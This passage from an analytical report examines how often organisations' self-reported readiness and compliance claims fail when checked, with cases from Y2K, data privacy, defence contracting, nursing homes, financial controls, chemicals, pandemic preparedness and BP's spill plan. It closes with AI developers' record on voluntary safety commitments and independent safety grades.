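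These findings can't be used to correct the 80% figure. Three failures in 14 is 21%, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 51%. The sample was not random, and it came from an earlier list than the one behind the 80% figure. The inspectors also looked for important systems with serious date problems, which would tend to exaggerate the rate of false claims. That choice makes it more striking that most of the compliant systems they found were easy cases.

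Commerce's new chief information officer, Roger Baker, had already warned the department's leadership in October 1998 that the reported number might be "too optimistic". He agreed with the inspectors' observations but not with every detail of their remedy. They wanted the bureaus to hand over test documents for all compliant systems. Baker instead hired a contractor to validate 40 of the most important systems and told the bureaus to submit independent validators' reports on all their critical systems. He also had the head of each bureau sign its monthly status report, so that someone with authority over the budget and staff would have to vouch for it.

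### Medical devices and other suppliers' claims

Many organisations had bought their computers and equipment from others, so they could be no surer of their own readiness than of their suppliers'. The US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, ran six critical systems but relied on 235 that belonged to other commands and agencies. It had no method for testing whether those 235 were compliant, according to Nextgov.

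The Pentagon had also demanded too little of its commercial suppliers. Lieberman described an audit of 35 large contracts for off-the-shelf information technology. Twenty lacked the Y2K clause that federal rules required, and none required anyone to test the products. Another audit covered GPS receivers, which depend on precise dates and times. The office in charge had not finished determining which receivers other organisations had bought and whether those receivers were compliant, mainly because many of the organisations did not cooperate. The Pentagon was reluctant at first but agreed to test more of the commercial receivers.

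Hospitals had an especially hard time checking manufacturers' Y2K claims because many medical devices contain embedded chips that a hospital can't easily inspect. The Department of Defense Inspector General noted that manufacturers advised hospitals not to test the devices for Y2K compliance. A hospital that followed this advice had to take the manufacturer's word. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, collected manufacturers' certifications in a public clearinghouse, which made the claims easier to find but added no evidence for them.

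Engineers at some hospitals tested their equipment and found that some devices manufacturers had certified as compliant were not. Federal auditors pressed for the test results behind the certifications. The Pentagon's medical staff joined meetings of an American Hospital Association group that evaluated manufacturers' results. Teams that included the inspector general's staff also visited manufacturers to review how they had tested their products. These visits let someone other than the manufacturer look at the evidence without the risk of hospitals interfering with delicate equipment.

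The FDA also assessed 80 manufacturing sites, and most of them raised only low concern. This is more reassuring than the hospital engineers' discoveries, but the two findings are compatible. If, for example, 99% of certified devices were compliant, a hospital with 3,000 of them would still expect to own about 30 that were not. The FDA's ratings were a reason to trust most manufacturers, but a hospital could not use them to identify which of its own devices were noncompliant.

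## How often do self-certified claims fail when checked in other fields?

Y2K was a single, unprecedented deadline, so its reporting failures might have been unusual. In other fields, organisations certify themselves year after year under settled rules. Outsiders have checked these claims against other evidence in data privacy, defence contracting, nursing homes, company accounts and chemical manufacturing, and the results were mostly poor too.

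### Privacy promises under Safe Harbor

From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union by joining Safe Harbor, a scheme managed by the US Commerce Department. A company joined by certifying that it followed seven privacy principles, and the department added it to a public list. In October 2008 the department said nearly 1,700 organisations had certified.

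In *The US Safe Harbor*, written for the privacy consultancy Galexia, Connolly (2008) reviewed all 1,597 entries on the Safe Harbor list that month. Removing duplicates, organisations that collected no European data and 462 lapsed members left 1,109 current members. Connolly then checked their websites for a privacy policy that mentioned Safe Harbor and named an independent body to handle complaints, as one of the seven Safe Harbor principles required. Only 348 members (31%) passed this and a few related checks.

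The most common failure was a policy with no information about who would handle a dispute, which ruled out 279 members. Connolly ruled out another 107 because they had chosen arbitration services that ordinary consumers couldn't afford. One of these charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum. Someone else might set a different price limit, but even if all 107 had passed every check, only 455 members, or 41%, would have passed.

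Connolly did not test the other six principles or look at how companies handled data. Companies with defective policies may have protected their customers well, and vice versa. The 31% is therefore only the share of members that met a basic requirement for written policies. It is surprisingly low, given that anyone with a web browser could have spotted the failures.

Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be current members of Safe Harbor. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year. Private privacy-seal programmes, which are supposed to check such claims, were still vouching for 36 of the 206. Connolly found no sign that American authorities had acted against any of these organisations, so the expected penalty was close to zero even though false claims were easy to detect. Galexia told the European Parliament in 2013 that compliance and enforcement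 had since improved somewhat, but that the level of false claims remained high.

### A defence contractor's security score

American defence contractors must protect sensitive military information on their own computers, and many grade themselves on how well they do it. The grade, which can range from −203 to 110, reflects how many of the security controls in a federal standard (NIST SP 800-171) a contractor has put in place.

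In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. The 246-point difference is more than three quarters of the scale. MORSECORP left the 104 in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company.

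The company admitted these facts when it settled the case. It also admitted that until January 2021, the month it reported its near-perfect score, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. The admissions do not establish whether the original score was a lie or a bad mistake, but the company could hardly have believed it during the eleven months after the consultant's warning. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outsider arrived at a lower one.

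The government learned of the problem from an insider. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, brought the lawsuit. One case shows how wrong a self-score can be, but not how often contractors' scores are wrong. The number of settlements doesn't show that either. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this settlement as only the ninth under a Justice Department initiative that began in 2021, and the Pentagon has many thousands of contractors.

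The Pentagon is now moving some of this grading to outsiders through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. It began writing the requirements into new contracts in November 2025, at first relying mostly on self-assessment. Under its published schedule, many contracts would require certification by outside assessors from November 2026.

### Serious falls in nursing homes

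American nursing homes must record residents' falls on a standard assessment form. The federal government uses these forms to calculate the fall rates it publishes for families choosing a home. When a resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The bill is a second record of the fall, from an organisation with no stake in the nursing home's rating.

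*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) checked nursing homes' own reports against hospital records for 150,828 falls between 2011 and 2015. It counted only residents who went to hospital from a nursing home and returned to the same home, so the home should have known about the fall. The homes had reported 57.5% of these falls as falls with major injury.

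Homes recorded some of the other falls but did not class the injury as major. The study's figures imply that this happened in roughly a fifth of cases, since homes recorded about 77% of the falls in some way. Staff may not have known how bad an injury was when the resident left for hospital, although they had two weeks to submit the form and could correct it later. They may also have played down injuries to protect the home's rating. The records don't show which explanation is right.

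*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), made a similar comparison for the year to June 2023. It found that homes had left out 18,369 of 42,236 falls, almost the same share as Sanghavi and colleagues had found about ten years earlier. An earlier HHS OIG report, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, found even worse reporting by agencies that care for people in their own homes.

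The share of falls that nursing homes left out varied widely, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. For-profit homes left out 45% and government-owned homes 33%. If every home had left out 43%, the published rates would be too low but would still rank the homes correctly. Because the omissions were uneven, a home with four serious falls that reported them all could look worse than a home with ten that reported three. Sanghavi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between the published fall rates and the rates they calculated from hospital bills, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

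The homes with the lowest published fall rates left out almost two thirds of the falls that the inspector general identified, while those with the highest rates left out about a third. Part of this difference arises because leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate. But families see only the published rate, and they had most reason to doubt the lowest ones. One large home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was well below the national average, and it had the top rating of five stars.

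The agency that runs Medicare agreed that it should make the data more accurate. It has started an audit programme and plans to use hospital bills as well when measuring falls, so that the published rates no longer depend entirely on nursing homes' own reports.

### Companies' reports on their financial controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of American public companies to report each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. A "material weakness" is a flaw in these controls that could let a significant error into the accounts.

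In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had later corrected their accounts and whose errors they could link to weak controls. They then checked what the companies had said about those controls at the time. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness. Most of the others had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

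Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from outside or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if their auditors had put in more effort or if management had recently changed. This pattern suggests that incentives mattered, but it doesn't show how many managers knew about weaknesses they didn't report, because managers who would rather not find a weakness may not look very hard.

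A later study by Rice, Weber and a colleague covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015), 134 of them had reported a weakness in their internal controls beforehand, and another 314 admitted to one only afterwards. The early reporters made up 20% of all the companies, but 30% of the 448 that admitted a weakness at some point. The 30% figure is the fairer test, because accounting errors don't always come from weak controls.

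The American Accounting Association reports that companies fared worse if they had disclosed a weakness before correcting their accounts. They were 5% to 10% more likely to face class action lawsuits than companies that had not, and their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 its main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities that all members had to adopt. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify them. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how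 much, so each company chose its own targets, much as OpenAI decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The study used the emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that 3,606 plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and in the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

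That last result is uncertain. When King and Lenox used a method that follows each company over time and so controls for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies had joined or left during the period, which limited this method's ability to detect a gap. Companies also reported their own emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.

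Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 2,735 plants up to 2001. They criticised King and Lenox for using a measure of output changes that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used each plant's number of employees and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. They still found no reduction in pollution at members' plants compared with similar non-member plants. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7% to 9% more toxic air pollution per employee.

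Together, the two studies are good evidence that membership did not make companies cut pollution faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Many members could still truthfully report reductions, because the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. But membership was not a reliable sign that a company was doing better than its competitors. The trade association later accepted the need for outside checks. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

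### Why the failure rates can't be averaged

| Field | Claim | Evidence used to check it | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | The company belongs to Safe Harbor and follows its principles | Company websites (Connolly) | Every entry on the list | 69% of current members failed basic checks |
| Defence contracting | The company's security score is 104 | An outside consultant's score (Department of Justice) | One company, after an insider sued | Score of −142 |
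| Nursing homes | The home has reported its serious falls | Hospital bills (Sanghavi and colleagues; HHS OIG) | All falls that met the study's criteria | 42.5% of falls missing or understated in 2011–15, 43% in 2022–23 |
| Financial controls | The company's controls are effective | Later corrections to the accounts (Rice and Weber) | Only companies known to have had a weakness | 68% had not reported it |
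| Chemicals | The company is continually reducing pollution | Plants' emissions reports (King and Lenox; Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) | Members and non-members across the industry | Members improved no faster than non-members |

The average of the failure rates for privacy, nursing homes and financial controls, about 60%, has no useful meaning because the studies counted different things. Connolly counted companies, the nursing-home studies counted falls, and Rice and Weber counted only companies they already knew had a weakness.

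The financial figure is particularly easy to misread because it measures the share of companies with weaknesses that made false claims, not the share of claims that were false. If 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and 68 of them declare their controls effective along with all 900 sound companies, then 68% of the weak companies have made a false claim, but only 7% of the claims (68 of 968) are false. An investor reading such a claim needs the second figure, which can't be calculated from Rice and Weber's study because it doesn't show how many companies have weaknesses. Rice and Weber also warn that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction.

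The choice of what to audit can distort a failure rate just as badly. Auditors with limited time usually look where they expect trouble, as many of the Y2K auditors did. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that auditors check the 100 most suspicious claims and find 40 of the false ones. Their report will give a failure rate of 40%, although only 5% of all the claims are false. The MORSECORP case is an extreme example, because it came to light through someone who already knew where the problem was.

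Selection can also make self-reports look better than they are. Sanghavi and colleagues describe a 2014 government audit that compared nursing homes' forms with their medical records and found disagreements about serious falls in 26% of the forms reviewed. However, all 25 homes had volunteered, and homes with something to hide were presumably less likely to do so. Connolly and the nursing-home researchers avoided both kinds of distortion by covering every case within their scope. Their failure rates are therefore more reliable than the one for financial controls, though each applies to a narrow type of claim.

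The checks also differed in what they counted as an error. A Safe Harbor member failed if its policy didn't name anyone to handle complaints, an omission that might never have harmed a customer, while a nursing home failed if it didn't report a resident's broken hip. Responsible Care has no failure rate, because its members promise to improve at their own pace and such a promise is hard to break.

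The choice of fields may also be biased, because researchers and inspectors tend to study self-reports that somebody already suspects, and fields with accurate reports may never be studied. For all these reasons, none of the rates can be used as the probability that an AI developer's claim is false. Comparisons within a single field are more useful, because the definition of an error stays the same while another factor varies.

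### When self-reports were accurate

The nursing-home data contain the clearest example of accurate self-reporting. The form also asks whether a new resident fell in the month before moving in. Sanghavi and colleagues checked these answers against hospital bills too and found that homes reported about 94% of major-injury falls from before the move, compared with 57.5% of those that happened in their own care. They had expected the opposite, since a home has to learn about earlier falls from relatives and medical records.

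Homes may report falls from the month before admission more fully because nobody blames them for a fall that happened before the resident arrived. But blame can't fully explain the difference, because homes were equally blameless for falls between two and six months before admission and reported only 33% to 44% of those, depending on the group of residents. A fall in the previous month was probably often the reason the resident needed a nursing home, so staff could hardly miss it, whereas an older fall was easier to overlook. The two questions about falls before admission are also broader than the one used for the published rates, since they cover any fall and not just those with major injury. Homes did report a larger share of the falls in their own care when the question was equally broad, but that share was about 77%, still well short of the 94% for falls in the month before admission.

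Companies' reports of weak financial controls were also informative. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) describes a study in which later revelations of fraud were about 80% to 90% more common at companies with a reported material weakness than at companies in general. This fits the earlier argument that admissions of a problem are easier to believe than claims of readiness, although outside auditors had also examined these controls. The absence of a reported weakness was much less informative, since only 36 of the 127 frauds in the study occurred at companies that had reported one beforehand.

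Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that companies that declared their controls effective without an auditor's opinion later corrected their accounts at a rate 46% higher than companies whose auditors had given one. The auditor's opinion may not explain the whole difference, because the companies allowed to omit it were generally smaller, and small companies may make more accounting errors anyway.

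## Do readiness ratings predict performance in a real emergency?

An organisation can describe its preparations accurately and still fail in an emergency because its equipment arrives too late, its staff have never worked together, or it prepared for a different danger. Hospital bills alone exposed falls that nursing homes had not reported, but only an emergency, or a close imitation of one, can show whether preparations work. Companies and governments had stated or scored their readiness before the year 2000 date change, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the COVID-19 pandemic, so outsiders could later compare those claims with what happened.

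### The quiet start to 2000

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) describes hundreds of computer faults after 1 January 2000, none of which caused serious disruption. In the United States, some Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, several areas had trouble with emergency calls, and a spy satellite system lost some of its capability. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led teams of Y2K consultants, says in an account quoted in the blog post *Y2K* that a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. For several days afterwards, he says, it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. A status report that counted the repair as finished would have been accurate, even though the repair itself caused the failure.

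The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, including about $8.5 billion within the federal government, so American officials were not very surprised by the result at home. They were more surprised by the mild results abroad. Early in 1999 the Senate committee had warned that the biggest impact might come in other countries, where preparations generally lagged. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank funding, found no significant difference in outcomes between countries that had started early and those that had started late.

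One reason is that embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery and other equipment, turned out to be much less dangerous than experts had feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. The lower rate was still a forecast, not a count of chips that failed in January, but it makes a night with few problems weaker evidence that the readiness ratings were accurate.

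Suppose a power station had 1,000 such chips and falsely claimed to have checked them all. If each chip independently had a 2% chance of failing, the station could expect about 20 failures and would almost certainly have had at least one. If each chip's chance of failing was 0.001%, the station had a 99% chance of having no failures. In that case, an observer who was 50% confident in the station's claim beforehand should have been only about 50.3% confident after midnight passed without trouble.

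Readiness also changed after outsiders had rated it. The Senate committee suspected that it had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back, which let them claim compliance for a while without solving the problem. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. A poor rating from mid-1999 could therefore have been correct at the time but seemed wrong in January 2000.

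The record of what went wrong is incomplete too. The organisations that had reported on their own readiness also reported their own results. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia, officially reported no incidents, although news services that the committee considered reliable had reported many in those countries. The committee could not verify the news reports, but it noted that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to publicise their problems. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people overseas were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

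The Cooperation Center nevertheless found that forecasts by national Y2K coordinators were almost always more accurate than those of outside organisations, many of which had dismissed the coordinators' statements as self-serving. The coordinators had reason to be cautious, because the public would soon see the results and hold them responsible.

This is evidence that some self-reports can be trusted, since no government could have hidden a national power cut or a banking collapse. But the centre was judging its own partners, who had been able to comment on a draft of its report. A coordinator's forecast of a quiet night could also come true because the danger was small, whether or not the country had made good repairs.

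### Did the repairs matter?

By early 2000 critics were asking whether organisations had spent too much on Y2K. They concluded that less spending would have been enough, because countries that had spent very different amounts had fared about equally well. The Cooperation Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The centre replied that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, that some countries' costs were easier to see, and that late starters had paid lower prices. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and automated tools later cut that to a few cents.

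Thomas likewise argues that the early spenders rescued the late starters by developing those tools and getting suppliers to fix their products. The *Y2K* post also quotes the results of several tests. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let no one in or out, and the time clocks needed for payroll stopped working. The following year a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles.

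These tests are better evidence than a comparison of national budgets, because they show what particular unrepaired systems did. But they are hand-picked, striking examples, so they don't show how common such faults were. The Cooperation Center said that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs, but that a "failure" in equipment with embedded chips often meant wrong management information and no loss of service. Much of the work on business software was therefore probably necessary, while some of the search for faulty chips probably wasn't, though engineers learned that only by looking.

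### Pandemic scores and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among members of the World Health Organization (WHO), require each country to report every year on its ability to detect and respond to the spread of disease, and countries score themselves in these reports. Since 2016 they have also been able to volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, in which a team of outside and domestic experts scores many of the same abilities.

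*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' scores for themselves with outside experts' scores from the same year, using 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries. The countries' own scores were 13 points higher on average on a 100-point scale. The scale's five levels are 20 points apart, so the average gap was about two thirds of a level. It was widest among countries in the middle of the scale. One possible explanation is that officials gave their own country credit for having a capacity, while the outside experts wanted to know whether it worked. Pentagon managers had made a similar mistake when they counted untested systems as Y2K compliant.

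The gap between countries' self-assessments and outside evaluations shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23. The prospect of an outside evaluation may have made countries more honest, but WHO had also rewritten both questionnaires so that their definitions matched better. The earliest self-assessments did not use the five levels. The latest figure also comes from only 22 evaluations, all of countries that volunteered. All the researchers work for WHO, which designed both assessments, and they acknowledge that there is no gold standard for judging either.

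The outside evaluators were stricter, but their scores did not predict how countries fared against COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) estimated infections per person and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as the population's age, the season and national income. Neither measure had a meaningful association with scores from the Joint External Evaluation or the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries published in October 2019. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates on both measures.

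Trust predicted infections better than the ratings did. If the association is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. Bollyky and colleagues argue that the ratings don't account for poor leadership or dysfunctional politics. A country with excellent laboratories deserves a high score for them even if its people ignore health advice. The scores could therefore be accurate and still fail to predict the outcome. Their designers meant them to identify gaps in countries' capacities, not to forecast the results of a pandemic.

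Two ratings of countries' preparedness for health emergencies agreed with each other much better than either predicted COVID deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.82 between the ratings, but only 0.31 and 0.37 between the ratings and countries' COVID death rates in the first half of 2020. Those two correlations were also in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. The agreement between the ratings is less reassuring because the index draws on measures from the Joint External Evaluation.

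Better-prepared countries may have reported more COVID deaths partly because they counted them more completely. Suppose a prepared country has 1,000 deaths and records 90% of them, while an unprepared country of the same size has 1,500 and records half. The official figures will show 900 deaths in the first country and 750 in the second, so the prepared country will appear to have done worse.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete data. After adjusting for completeness and age, they also found a statistically borderline link between higher index scores and lower death rates at 300 days. Bollyky and colleagues had also corrected for age and under-reporting and found no link, so the new finding does not overturn their earlier result.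 The two teams used different outcomes and statistical models, but a strong relationship would probably have shown up in both analyses.

Whether readiness scores appear to predict performance also depends on when researchers count the deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

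These studies tested outside ratings, not countries' self-assessments. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research that comes closer to testing self-assessments. Between 2010 and 2016, a 10% increase in a country's score under the International Health Regulations was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease events. Countries must have assessed themselves for most of those scores, since outside evaluations began only in 2016. This association doesn't prove that the capacities prevented outbreaks, but it suggests that self-assessments may be informative about ordinary outbreaks, even if no rating predicted the course of a pandemic.

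### BP's plan for an oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig left a BP well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) had covered a worse spill, in which an exploration well lost 250,000 barrels a day. The plan listed skimming vessels, which collect oil from the sea surface, with a combined recovery rate of 491,721 barrels a day. PBS, citing the Washington Post, reported that by early July skimmers had averaged fewer than 900 barrels a day, less than 0.2% of that rate.

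This comparison is too harsh, because skimmers can't collect oil that isn't there. IADC's *BP's Role*, an archived page from the national commission on the spill, puts the claimed capacity at nearly ten times the highest estimates of the leak. The leak was roughly a fifth of the size of the plan's worst case. Response crews also dealt with much of the oil in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* summarises the government's estimate that they captured 17% of the oil at the well, dispersed 16% with chemicals, burned 5% and skimmed 3%. Another 37% evaporated, dissolved or dispersed naturally, which leaves 22%. Skimmers still collected only about an eighth of the oil that nothing else removed (3 of 25 percentage points).

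BP's wording helps to explain the discrepancy. The plan stated that the response "may include attempting to skim" with vessels that had this combined rate. Read literally, this wording describes the contractors' equipment and is not a promise to recover any particular amount of oil. The rate was "derated", meaning already discounted from the equipment's full capacity, but it was still a sum over individual vessels and could not show whether they would reach thick oil, stay in it and have somewhere to put what they collected. Port Technology's *Recovering oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill* reports that skimming crews often lacked aerial guidance to the thickest slicks, had logistical problems, and lost access to some of the best areas to crews using fire or dispersants.

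A reader could have found one weakness in the plan before the spill. The plan listed temporary storage for 299,066 barrels, which skimmers working at the claimed rate would have filled in less than 15 hours. Vessels could unload and return, but they would not be skimming during that time.

Federal officials had approved BP's oil spill response plan anyway. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, points out that the plan listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife and didn't explain how to handle a deepwater blowout. BP's only tested way of stopping one was to drill a relief well, which takes months, according to IADC. The officials' approval therefore gave the public little reason to trust the plan.

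The offshore regulator, BSEE, later acknowledged in its *Guidance to Owners and Operators of Offshore Facilities* (2012) that the calculated capacity of all the listed equipment had overestimated how much oil crews could remove. As well as checking that capacity against the worst-case spill, the regulator would now consider whether the equipment, support vessels, staff and travel times allowed a workable response. It also encouraged companies to plan for supplies beyond the 30 days the rules required.

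### What a fair test needs

An emergency is a fair test of readiness claims if it is severe enough that unprepared organisations would probably fail, if some of those making the claims are better prepared than others, and if someone else measures the results. None of the three emergencies fully met these conditions.

| Emergency | Severe enough? | Differences in readiness? | Who measured the results? |
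|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes for much business software, apparently not for most embedded chips | Large early in 1999, smaller after late repairs | Mostly the organisations and countries themselves |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Large | Countries, with researchers correcting for missed deaths |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes, though milder than the plan's worst case | None to compare, since only one company responded | The federal government |

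COVID-19 came closest to testing whether readiness ratings predict performance, but so many other things affected infections and deaths that a rating's usefulness might have been hard to detect. The Deepwater Horizon spill was the clearest test of a single claim, but it can't show whether a company with a better plan would have recovered more oil.

The claim also has to be specific enough for events to contradict it. BP's figure was badly misleading, but anyone could later compare it with the number of barrels collected.

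An emergency's severity matters most when an organisation comes through it unharmed. Suppose a prepared organisation would fail in 10% of emergencies and an unprepared one in 50%. An observer who is initially 50% confident that an organisation is prepared should become 64% confident if it succeeds and 17% confident if it fails. In a milder emergency, success would be weaker evidence of preparedness, as it was for the power station.

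Organisations can get such evidence before a disaster. Chrysler tested the date change on real equipment more than two years early and found faults while there was still time to repair them. An oil company can test part of its spill response by sending skimmers out at short notice and having an outsider time how long they take to reach a target, fill their tanks and unload. WHO's system includes simulation exercises as well as scores. The weakness of a drill is that participants usually know it is one and may prepare only for that day.

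## Have AI developers done what they said they would do?

Outsiders can test some of a developer's claims without waiting for an emergency. For example, they can check whether a company published a document by February as promised, or gave a research team the fifth of its computing power that it had pledged. The leading developers can show that they did much of what they promised the US government in 2023. But some companies missed a clear deadline, and four of the largest have loosened their promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

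### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have both staff and outsiders try to break their models' defences, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

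In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question where this material showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

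The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) They did next worst on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties. They averaged 34% on this, and eight companies scored zero.

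These scores do not mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises, because the study counted undisclosed work as no work. The companies had never promised to publish evidence of their work, except on public reporting. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. The low score on bounties is better evidence of broken promises, because a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it.

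The method also favoured the companies in some ways. The researchers relied on the companies' own statements, so a company could earn a point for a safeguard that it described but did not use. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing safety information, because they all belonged to the same US government consortium. Only seven got a point for joining a forum that actually shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing information with the government.

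A company may also have kept a promise without changing its practices. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. We can't tell from their study what any of the companies would have done without the commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

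The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices in general, not only on whether they kept their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the fourth edition in July. Seven outside experts graded the companies using 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence available up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

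Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C. The table also shows which of the nine companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and which had published the safety framework those commitments required.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes | Yes |
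| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No |

The grades are expert opinions, and a different panel might have been more lenient. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are known for their concerns about advanced AI. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their letter grades, since the White House study used a different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of the rest.

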